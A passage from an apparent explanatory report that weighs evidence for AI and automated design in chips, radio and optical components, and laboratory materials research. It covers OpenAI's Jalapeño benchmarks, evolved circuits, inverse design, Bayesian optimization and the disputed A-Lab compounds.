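OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark. On three openly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput, and it completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast.

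These are figures per watt, and Jalapeño's rated power is half that of the GB300 (700 watts compared with 1,400). For Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models, OpenAI's numbers work out as follows:

Jalapeño: 18,195 tokens per second per kilowatt × 0.7 kW ≈ 12,700 per chip

GB300: 11,862 tokens per second per kilowatt × 1.4 kW ≈ 16,600 per chip

Jalapeño therefore produced about 50% more output per watt and 23% less per chip. Output per watt is a sensible measure for a company whose data centres are short of power, but a buyer who can't get enough chips would care about output per chip.

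Shan and colleagues checked the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab, though all the published numbers came from OpenAI. They did not run the full set of tests or see results from AgentX, their preferred benchmark, which uses longer conversations that are closer to real use. They also consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño uses a newer type of memory than the GB200 and GB300. NVIDIA's Rubin chips use the same newer memory and were already starting to reach customers in August. SemiAnalysis estimates, drawing on NVIDIA's claims, that a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system.

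Even if Jalapeño clearly beat Rubin, that would be weak evidence that AI can design chips. Most of Jalapeño's advantage seems to come from its architecture and memory, which people chose, and the AI models' known contribution was to shrink some of its arithmetic circuits.

AI did more of the programming once the chips arrived. A chip needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as the attention step of a language model. Infobae reports that OpenAI's models raised the speed of one attention test from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The starting point was so low that almost any competent work would have produced a huge gain, so OpenAI's comparison with its own experts is more useful. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI's engineers had made this programming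 easier by giving Jalapeño a predictable structure, in which software specifies exactly where data goes and when.

OpenAI does not seem to have put the chip into service yet. In August it planned to start by the end of 2026 with a limited number of systems and add more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) still described this as a plan. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data centre. The chips' reliability cannot be known until they have run for months in large numbers.

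### AMD and the commercial design tools

OpenAI has since applied its models to AMD's processors, where the baselines are much harder to beat because AMD has been refining its graphics processors for many years. OpenAI reports that its model improved PPA by up to 14% on parts of a flagship design by rewriting the RTL. The model used Synopsys tools to check that each new version behaved like the old one and to measure the result. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

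AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. This is a stronger endorsement than a press release, because a company with an established product has a lot to lose from a faulty circuit. But "up to 14%" is the best result, and OpenAI gives no average. OpenAI also says the work achieved about a year of progress in less than five months, but it doesn't explain how it estimated a normal year's progress. The account comes from OpenAI, and AMD is its partner in the work.

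The same account describes a test involving whole processors, none of which was manufactured. OpenAI gave five of its models two small open-source RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asked them to increase the number of instructions each core could complete per second. In a second task, the models had to design a core from written requirements and choose how to divide its work into stages. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score when improving existing cores. All five models did better when starting from the requirements.

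OpenAI offers a simpler explanation for this than a talent for architecture. Models that started afresh could leave out features of the original cores, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for speed in the test. A core could also grow to 16 times its original area without penalty, which no commercial team would accept. The clock speeds were estimates from a synthesis tool, which can drop sharply during layout, as Frostbite's did.

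Most commercial AI tools do a narrower job. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus use machine learning to adjust the settings of layout software and run it repeatedly in search of better power, performance and area (PPA). Both companies advertise smaller, faster chips and less work for engineers, and cite customers' tape-outs as proof. As with AlphaChip, a tape-out shows that a customer trusted the result, but not how close an engineer could have come to it with the same layout software and a few days of computing time.

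NVIDIA also reports using language models in its design teams. Its ChipNeMo project trained models on the company's internal documents and code to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for EDA tools and summarize bug reports. This may save a good deal of time, but the engineers still design the circuits. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate Synopsys's tools as an expert would, which would combine the two kinds of product.

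### Building the missing comparison

For a single circuit, a fair comparison is easy. A company already has the human version, and it can synthesize both versions with the same PDK and the same timing target. But companies leave out how much effort went into each version. If engineers spent two days on a multiplier and a model then used a week of computing time to improve it, the model's 15% improvement could be due to the extra week. The comparison should give the engineers the same extra week, and conventional optimization software the same computing time. The AlphaChip dispute showed how much the result depends on giving conventional software equal computing time.

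The effect of AI is much harder to measure for a whole chip. A second team would have to design Jalapeño again from the same specification without AI, which would cost far more than any company would pay. Comparing Jalapeño with earlier chips wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because the team, the budget, the design tools and Broadcom's share of the work also differ between projects. Companies also choose which projects to publicize, and they have little reason to announce those in which a model's bad suggestions wasted months of work.

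A cheaper option, which nobody seems to have tried publicly, is to randomly choose which of a large chip's dozens of blocks engineers design with AI, then record the hours, bugs and final power, performance and area for every block. Engineers would learn from one block to the next, and one group might get more of the easy blocks by chance, but data from a few chips would reduce both problems. OpenAI would be well placed to run such a trial because it has a second generation of Jalapeño close to tape-out and a third in development.

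## Unconventional components designed by algorithm, then built and measured

Digital designers build from standard gates, and the process design kit fixes the shape of each one. In an antenna, a radio filter or an optical component, the shape determines what the part does. Engineers traditionally pick a known shape and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, they specify the behaviour they want, and a program computes a structure that produces it.

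Researchers have built and measured many parts designed this way, so the evidence is firmer than for VerCore or Redwood. But much of the design software contains no learned model, and some of it is decades old. The results are evidence about automated design in general and only partly about machine learning.

### Two routes to a shape

A program that fills a 25 by 25 grid, making each square either metal or empty, has 2⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁸, possible patterns to choose from. A computer that had tried a billion billion patterns every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶.

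One way around this is to test a small number of patterns and build on the best. A genetic algorithm starts with a group of random patterns and scores each one. It then makes a new group by combining parts of the high-scoring patterns and flipping a few squares at random. The method works with any score, including one measured on a real device, but every pattern needs its own simulation or measurement.

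The other way is to follow a gradient, which lists how much the score would change if the material in each square changed slightly. The obvious method of finding it, called finite differences, is to simulate the original pattern once, then once more for each square with only that square altered. For 625 squares, that takes 626 simulations.

The adjoint method takes two, however many squares there are. An electromagnetic simulator solves a large set of linear equations:

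A x = b

Here *b* is the wave sent in at the input, *x* is the resulting field at every point, and *A* contains the physical laws and the material in each square. Let the score be F = cᵀx, where *c* picks out the field at the output, and let *p* be the material value of one square. Changing *p* alters *A* and *x* but not *b*, so:

(∂A/∂p) x + A (∂x/∂p) = 0

∂F/∂p = cᵀ(∂x/∂p) = −cᵀA⁻¹ (∂A/∂p) x

The expensive part, cᵀA⁻¹, is the same for every square. The program can compute it once, by running a second simulation with the source at the output:

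Aᵀ y = c

∂F/∂p = −yᵀ (∂A/∂p) x

The term ∂A/∂p is zero except at the square in question, so the program only has to multiply the two fields there. Changing a square affects the output if the incoming wave reaches it and a disturbance there would reach the output.

A toy device with two squares shows the arithmetic. Let their material values be 2 and 3, with the source at the first square and the output at the second:

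A = [[2, −1], [−1, 3]], b = (1, 0), c = (0, 1)

The forward simulation gives x = (0.6, 0.2), and the backward one gives y = (0.2, 0.4). The gradient is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12 for the first square and −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08 for the second. Raising the first value from 2 to 2.01 lowers the output from 0.2 to about 0.1988, matching the predicted drop of 0.0012.

A design typically takes several hundred such steps, according to *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* by Schul, Mason and colleagues. At 300 steps, the 625-square grid would need 600 simulations with the adjoint method and 187,800 with finite differences. The program stops at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, though a very different one might be better. It also needs material values that vary smoothly, so it usually starts with imaginary materials between the two real ones and later forces each square to be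 one or the other.

### Circuits evolved on real hardware

The adjoint method needs equations for the device, whereas a genetic algorithm can work on hardware that nobody has modelled. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the 1996 experiment that first did this on an FPGA. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells. The circuit had no clock, which would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long.

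A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of the 100 cells. The program loaded 50 strings onto the chip in turn, fed each circuit ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output differed between the two pitches. For the next generation, it kept the best string and bred the other 49 from high-scoring ones. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The final circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and needed only 32 cells. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected they affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

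A circuit like this depends on the conditions in which it evolved. Thompson's worked over the 10°C range around 31°C that the chip had been through during the run, but its output flickered at 43°C and at 23.5°C. When he moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He did not try it on a second chip, but he expected trouble there too, since no two chips have exactly the same delays. He proposed solving this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and voltages.

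In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe attempts to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial.

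The scoring rule was part of the problem. It rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise, because the search had otherwise failed to get started. It also sampled the frequency for only two milliseconds, and a stray radio signal could stay steady for that long. A longer measurement in a shielded room would probably have revealed that these circuits were picking up stray signals.

Even the real oscillators were fragile. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by up to 30%, and some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The circuits did not oscillate in simulations that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

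A program that searches for designs in a simulator can use only the effects that the simulator includes. Its designs may also rely on the simulator's errors, so engineers still have to build and measure them. Linden, Hornby and colleagues built and measured an antenna designed this way for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006. Their program stored each antenna as a list of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. It scored each antenna on how well it matched the radio's electronics and how strongly it transmitted in the required directions, and the search produced an irregularly bent wire.

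On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventional ones designed by a contractor. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one about five. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the team revised the scoring, then evolved and prototyped a new antenna within a month. The comparison covers only one contractor's design, though, and an engineer who had started with the same kind of bent wire might have done better. People also chose the general type of antenna and, for the second version, ruled out branching wires because they had been hard to make precisely enough.

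### Optical components and manufacturing variation

The adjoint method has helped take inverse design from university laboratories into commercial chip factories. One of its standard products is the wavelength demultiplexer, which separates light of different wavelengths so that each can carry its own data. Schul and colleagues compare four silicon versions. Their figures for loss and leakage, converted here from decibels, are:

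| Year | Channels | Spacing between channels | Light lost | Leakage between channels | Area | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 250 nm | 34–42% | 7.9% | 8 µm² | University |
| 2018 | 3 | 40 nm | 41–48% | 8.5% | 25 µm² | University |
| 2024 | 4 | 20 nm | 37–53% | 0.3–1.3% | 224 µm² | Commercial factory |
| 2025 | 2 | 15 nm | 35–59% | 0.008% | 279 µm² | University |

The newer devices separate much closer wavelengths with far less leakage, but they are larger and let no more light through. The 2025 device includes extra filters outside the region that the program optimized, which may account for part of its low leakage.

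The 2024 device, designed by Google, is the most useful for judging whether such parts can be mass-produced. Its performance was consistent across 34 chips. In an earlier test of four components from a commercial factory, results varied by ±0.6 decibels (about 15%) across three pieces of a wafer. Another team combined several inverse-designed parts to send 1.12 terabits per second without errors.

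Optimized shapes often contain islands and gaps too small for commercial equipment to print, and a design must pass thousands of rule checks before a factory will accept it. Engineers can write minimum widths and gaps into the optimization, or start it from a shape that already works. In one test on a part that combines several light patterns in one channel, 87% of the designs that started from a known shape met the factory's rules, compared with 13% of those from the conventional method.

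A design that passes every check can still come out slightly wrong, for example because the etching removed too much or too little material. Designers usually guard against this by simulating three versions at every step (ideal, over-etched and under-etched) and optimizing their combined score. Suppose design A transmits 95% of the light when perfect but 60% and 70% in the other two cases, while design B transmits 88%, 84% and 85%. Scoring only the ideal version would favour A, but averaging all three would favour B, by about 86% to 75%.

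This triples the number of simulations and assumes that the three versions have the same basic layout. A very small gap may close up during manufacturing, which gives a shape unlike any of the three. Some researchers therefore have the program predict the printed shape and score that instead. Others have trained neural networks on manufactured samples to predict and correct the deviations.

### Radio circuits and learned simulators

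Machine learning has a larger role in radio circuits. Researchers often replace the slow electromagnetic simulator with a surrogate model, a neural network trained on simulated examples to predict how a new pattern will behave. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a surrogate for the combiner of a Doherty amplifier. The combiner joins the outputs of two amplifiers so that the whole device stays efficient when the signal is weak. The researchers divided it into a 15 by 15 grid, simulated about 75,000 patterns, and expanded these to 600,000 training examples. The trained network lets a genetic algorithm score more than a thousand patterns a second.

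The 75,000 simulations used to train the network would be enough for 125 adjoint designs, if each takes 600. But a computing cluster can run the training simulations all at once, while each adjoint step has to wait for the one before. The network can also be reused for later designs with the same grid and materials. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* notes that in conventional optimization, the information gained in one search is usually lost.

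A surrogate is also least reliable for patterns unlike its training examples, and a search tends to select patterns whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Engineers therefore need to check the final design with the full simulator or a measurement. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes a generative model, similar to those that produce images, that proposes layouts in seconds. The proposals missed their targets by 0.77 decibels on average, but that figure was calculated with the surrogate, so the two filters the researchers built are better evidence.

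In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) also built and measured their amplifier, though the algorithm designed only its combiner. The amplifier's output stayed between about 23 and 27 watts across its frequency range, which is steady for a wideband amplifier.

The best-known work comes from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, which published its method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024 and used it to design antennas, filters and broadband amplifiers. Princeton Engineering (2025) says that designs which used to take weeks of skilled work now take hours. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* says that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, whereas Electronics For You says that the layouts matched expert designs and outperformed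 them in some cases. The second claim is safer, because an amplifier can be better than others on one measure and worse on another.

The group has since automated more of the design process. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, presented in 2025, combined inverse design with reinforcement learning to produce power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) also automates the choice of topology, meaning which components the circuit has and how they connect. Choosing a topology is a small architectural decision, which goes further than drawing metal shapes for a circuit that people have laid out.

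Companies have started using similar methods. Sphere Semi, a startup in Palo Alto, reports that its radio switches leak about a quarter as much power as earlier designs, that its filters are more than 30% smaller, and that the chips worked at the first attempt. These claims appear in *Custom End-to-End AI System Multiplies Productivity and Boosts RFIC Performance*, an account by Keysight, whose design software Sphere Semi used. The account doesn't specify the earlier designs.

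These are analog circuits, which the Verilog benchmarks don't cover, but they provide little evidence about whether an algorithm could design the amplifiers in a neural implant. At 30 GHz, a radio wave is one centimetre long in air, so a pattern of metal a few millimetres across can redirect it. At 10 kHz, near the top of the range for nerve signals, the wavelength is 30 kilometres, so the same pattern has almost no effect on the wave. A nerve amplifier's performance depends mainly on the choice of transistors and currents. Inverse design is more relevant to an implant's wireless link. It is also more relevant to the shape of the implant's electrodes, because similar equations govern the electric field in tissue.

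### New components and missing explanations

Most of these devices are known components, such as filters, antennas and demultiplexers, in new shapes. Engineers specified which component to produce and what it had to achieve. This is mainly the second of the four degrees, implementing a human specification, although the program can choose from far more shapes than an engineer normally considers.

A few devices have a better claim to be new. Corning used inverse design for a single compact coupler that connects a chip to 14 light patterns in optical fibre at once. Schul and colleagues also describe a magnetic film under 49 currents, which a computer adjusts separately until waves in the film behave as required, so one device can perform different functions. Andrii Chumak, who works on such devices, told Physics World that researchers only need to build "a highly reconfigurable medium" and give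 a computer control of it. As in Thompson's experiment, the program works on the physical device. The evolved radio did something nobody had asked for, but it was useless as an oscillator.

Sengupta said of his group's circuits that "Humans cannot really understand them". Engineers can still use a passive part such as a filter without a simple explanation of what each patch of metal does. A simulator can predict the filter's behaviour from the laws of electromagnetism, and engineers can measure how much of a signal it reflects and passes at each frequency. At ordinary power levels, those measurements are all they need to use it in a larger circuit.

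Thompson's circuit is a much harder case, because no simulation predicted its behaviour. Without knowing which physical effects it relied on, an engineer can't list the conditions to test. Temperature was an obvious one, but few people would think to check whether an oscillator still works after a soldering iron is unplugged.

A design is also harder to fix when no one can explain how it works. An engineer who understands a filter can often tell which dimension to change when it is tuned slightly too high. Engineers usually revise an irregular pattern by running the program again, as the NASA team did when the orbit changed. That works if the error is in the requirements, but if the simulator is wrong, the next design may have the same fault. *AI-driven designs reshape the future of wireless chip technology* reports that Sengupta still wants human designers to correct errors.

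Researchers are trying to make such designs easier to inspect. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) reports measurements of a pixelated filter's electric field, which can show where the signal travels and whether it agrees with the simulation. A 2026 conference paper on low-noise amplifiers from Sengupta's group, cited in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026), instead offers a choice of style from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive". If the performance gap between the two is small, many companies will probably prefer a classical circuit that their engineers can repair.

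## Laboratory experiments on materials and manufacturing steps

Engineers who want to etch a deeper hole in a chip or make a more conductive plastic film often have no simulator accurate enough to search with, so they have to test each candidate in a real experiment. The budget rarely allows many. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, put the cost of one experiment on a silicon wafer at more than $1,000. Thompson's evolved circuit took about 250,000 tests, which would cost about $250 million at $1,000 each.

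Bayesian optimization is meant for such cases. A program builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. Most of this work belongs to the narrowest degree of design, because people have already chosen the process and the program tunes its settings.

### How a program picks the next experiment

Suppose a researcher bakes plastic films at temperatures between 50 and 110 °C and scores their quality. The first three films scored 52 at 50 °C, 55 at 70 °C and 54 at 90 °C. A program must choose the temperature for the fourth.

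It starts with a Gaussian process, a model that gives every untested temperature a predicted score and an uncertainty. In this example, the model assumes before any measurement that scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and that similar temperatures give similar scores. For two temperatures *d* degrees apart, it assumes this correlation:

correlation = exp(−(d / 20)²)

This gives 0.78 for temperatures 10 degrees apart, 0.37 for 20 degrees and 0.11 for 30 degrees. Let *K* be the table of correlations among the three tested temperatures, and *k* the list of correlations between those three and a new one. The model then calculates a weight for each measurement:

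w = K⁻¹ k

prediction = 50 + w · (scores − 50)

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − w · k)

At 80 °C, *k* is (0.105, 0.779, 0.779) and the weights are (−0.135, 0.626, 0.551), so:

prediction = 50 − (0.135 × 2) + (0.626 × 5) + (0.551 × 4) ≈ 55.1

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − 0.902) ≈ 3.1

The program also needs a rule for choosing, called an acquisition function. The most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula:

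expected improvement = (prediction − best) × Φ(z) + uncertainty × φ(z)

Here *z* is (prediction − best) / uncertainty, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The results for four untested temperatures are:

| Temperature | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 53.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
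| 80 °C | 55.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 °C | 52.4 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 110 °C | 51.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The program picks 110 °C, even though it has the lowest predicted score of the four. The model's predictions are uncertain at that end of the range, so a much better film could be there. If the fourth film turns out badly, the predictions near 110 °C fall and 80 °C becomes the likely next choice.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) says the method works best with fewer than 20 variables and at most a few hundred experiments. The method doesn't need the equations that the adjoint method relies on, but it depends on the assumed correlation. If film quality changed sharply every five degrees, the model above would greatly understate the uncertainty at 80 °C.

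### Engineers and algorithms on a simulated etch

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, tested Bayesian optimization in a contest against the company's engineers. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide using plasma, an electrically charged gas. Players set 11 parameters, such as pressure, power and gas flow, and received six measurements of the hole and a picture of its cross-section. They had to meet all the targets at once.

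Lam used a simulator calibrated with existing data instead of real wafers, because wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison and real tests would have cost too much. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes added another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the targets.

Three senior and three junior process engineers took part, and the best of them, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. The junior engineers spent about twice as much as the senior ones for the same progress. The team then ran three Bayesian algorithms 100 times each, starting every run with 32 random recipes:

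| Who chose the recipes | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 13 of 300 runs beat $105,000 |
| Engineer, then algorithm, with an early handover | 20–43% of runs beat $105,000, depending on the algorithm |
| Engineer, then algorithm, with the best handover and algorithm | Median cost of $52,000 |

The algorithms were given no information about plasma and wasted experiments on hopeless settings. The engineers knew roughly what each setting does and made quick progress at first, but they slowed down near the target, where fixing one measurement often spoiled another. In 95% of their recipes, the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time, whereas the algorithms changed many at once, which seems to have helped near the target.

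In the combined runs, the engineer also gave the algorithm a narrower range for each setting. That alone raised a random recipe's chance of success to 0.27%, 90 times what it was before. When the engineer handed over later than the best point, the total cost rose again, because the engineer paid for recipes that gave the algorithm little useful information.

The algorithms' higher price per recipe put them at a disadvantage but can't explain most of the gap. They submitted one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, or $1,250 per recipe. The team let one algorithm continue past the limit, and reaching the target cost $739,000. At the engineers' price per recipe, the same run would still have cost more than $450,000.

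The saving of about half is less certain to carry over to a factory. The figure comes from comparing many runs of an algorithm with a single run by one engineer. The team also found the best handover point only by trying five, and an engineer working on a new process would have to guess it. The algorithms couldn't use the pictures or any written knowledge of etching. A language model might now supply some of that knowledge, but the contest didn't include one.

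### From the simulator to real equipment

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) had an algorithm work before the engineer rather than after. The algorithm searched for laser settings to cut production wafers into separate chips and found a configuration that met the requirements. A process engineer then refined settings from the search for one more round. The study compared both results with a standard configuration and with an engineer's improvement of that standard. Strength was measured by bending chips until they broke, using 15 chips for each side in the final check and 10 during the search. Including the engineer's improved standard makes the comparison fairer than testing the algorithm only against factory defaults.

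*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports much larger savings, with a new method finding a recipe in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's method and 84 for a senior engineer. But the researchers took the last two figures from another publication and did not rerun those methods on their own task. The 84 probably comes from Lam's contest, since $105,000 buys exactly 84 recipes in batches of four. If so, the comparison uses results from two different problems. The researchers did run ordinary Bayesian optimization on their own task without human help, and it failed to find a correct recipe, much as it had in Lam's simulator.

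Kanarik and colleagues expected engineers to have trouble accepting recipes that no one could explain. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* offers one solution. After an algorithm had tuned four settings for growing gallium oxide, a semiconductor, the researchers extracted a rule from its results for adjusting temperature first and then the other three settings in turn. After 58 runs, a person following the rule had grown films nearly as good as the algorithm's best. This shows that a search can leave engineers with knowledge they can apply themselves. It doesn't show that people can do without the algorithm, because the person had the benefit of the earlier search.

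### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

A self-driving laboratory connects such a program to robots that make and measure the samples. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). People choose target compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes propose ingredients and temperatures, and robots mix the powders and heat them in furnaces. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program uses the reactions observed so far to suggest a new recipe.

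The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these and two more made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

The dispute is about how the A-Lab identified its products. It used X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter from regularly arranged atoms and produce peaks at particular angles. Software then used a procedure called Rietveld refinement to adjust a model of the crystal until the calculated peaks matched the measured ones. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own positions. In real materials, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, and many of these disordered versions were already known.

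One target contained three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, in an ordered arrangement. The ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, which was missing from the measurement. Leeman and colleagues compared the size of the crystal's repeating unit with those of pure magnesium oxide and pure nickel oxide, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

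A quarter of the metal atoms were therefore nickel, as planned, but they were mixed randomly among the magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

In other cases, the peaks could hardly have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions produce nearly identical peaks. Five of the claimed compounds appear to be disordered materials, related to the pigment Naples Yellow, that chemists reported in the 1980s.

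Leeman and colleagues counted the problems in the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classified as full successes. A product could have more than one:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Calculated peaks fit the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the prediction | 8 |
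| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

The A-Lab team replied in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then re-examined the measurements by hand and judged four of those successes inconclusive, which left 36 of 57. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis.

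The critics were right about novelty, and the team largely accepts this in its correction. Whether the A-Lab made its targets depends partly on the definition of success, because the team counts partly disordered versions. Leeman and colleagues also had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, which they admit gave them poorer measurements than the originals. The corrected work is good evidence that robots can plan and carry out syntheses, although only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their targets. The program for revising recipes improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had no yield at first.

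*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends checking ambiguous results with a second, independent kind of measurement. The corrected figures also take time to spread. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats the claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

A more recent test suggests that the predictions themselves cause many of the failures. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients for 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Only three previously unreported compounds formed in a predicted ordered structure, and ten of the 34 came out disordered. The team chose melting partly for its speed, so some of the others might form by a slower method.

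A model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula alone would have been a useful filter. It gave nine of the ten disordered compounds a risk above 50%, compared with 18–20% for the three successes. Expert knowledge also helps. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chemists kept to one well-understood family of compounds and succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. As in Lam's contest, the search worked much better after people had narrowed it.

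### Materials meant to touch tissue

Designers of neural implants want electrodes that are both soft and conductive. One candidate is PEDOT:PSS, a mixture of two polymers. *PEDOT:PSS*, a review of its use in bioelectronics, explains that PEDOT carries the current, while PSS lets PEDOT disperse in water so it can be coated onto a surface. The film's conductivity varies greatly with how the film is made.

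Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, searched for a better way to make electronic polymer films. In *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had it vary seven settings at once, including the additives, the coating speed and temperature, and the solvent used to rinse the film. These settings allowed 933,120 combinations, which one robot would need nearly 27 years to try at about 15 minutes per sample.

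Polybot tested 75 recipes. The first 30 were spread evenly over the whole range, and Bayesian optimization chose the other 45. For each film, a camera checked how well the polymer covered the surface, and a probe measured conductivity at eight places. The robot made every film at least twice and discarded unreliable results. When choosing the next recipe, the program ranked candidates by expected improvement in conductivity, then favoured those likely to give good coverage.

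The team used one of the best recipes to coat a larger area of 100 square centimetres. That film's conductivity averaged more than 4,500 siemens per centimetre, among the highest values for this material. The result was partly due to the researchers, who repeated the solvent rinse twice more for the larger film. Wang and colleagues say that the conductivity "may not be groundbreaking" and that the main gain is efficiency. They don't compare the search with a human expert or a simpler algorithm, so the size of that gain is unknown.

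The search also showed that high concentrations of one additive, DMSO, reduced coverage. A separate large film made with DMSO had many defects, which is consistent with this finding.

These experiments did not test the film as an implant. The team coated silicon, glass and laminated paper, and put nothing into an animal. Besides conducting well, a good implanted electrode must pass current safely into salt water, stay attached and cause little scarring, and Polybot measured none of these properties. The search would still have ranked a high-conductivity recipe near the top if it made the film peel off in body fluid.

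A second line of work aims to keep electrodes attached to tissue. A hydrogel, a soft network of polymer and water, might hold an electrode still if it stuck firmly to wet tissue. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-driven de novo design* that conventional gels stick poorly under water and that chemists usually improve them by trial and error.

According to *Adhesives Inspired by Marine Organisms*, a group led by Gong looked for common patterns in 24,707 proteins that living things use to stick to surfaces. The group chose six chemical building blocks to imitate those patterns and made 180 gels with different proportions of them. *AI for bioactive materials* reports that models trained on the results from these gels then proposed new mixtures, several of which the group made and tested. The best had an adhesive strength above about one megapascal on glass under water, roughly the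 weight of ten kilograms on each square centimetre, and kept their grip when repeatedly detached and reattached, as *Harnessing Phase Separation for the Development of High‐Performance Hydrogels* describes.

These are large, well-measured gains in stickiness, and the number of samples is realistic for a chemistry group. But unlike hard, clean glass, a nerve is soft, moves constantly and reacts to what touches it. A strong bond could also injure the tissue when a surgeon removes the device. The adhesion figures don't show how long such a gel would hold an implant in place or how much scar would form around it.

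### When each result takes weeks

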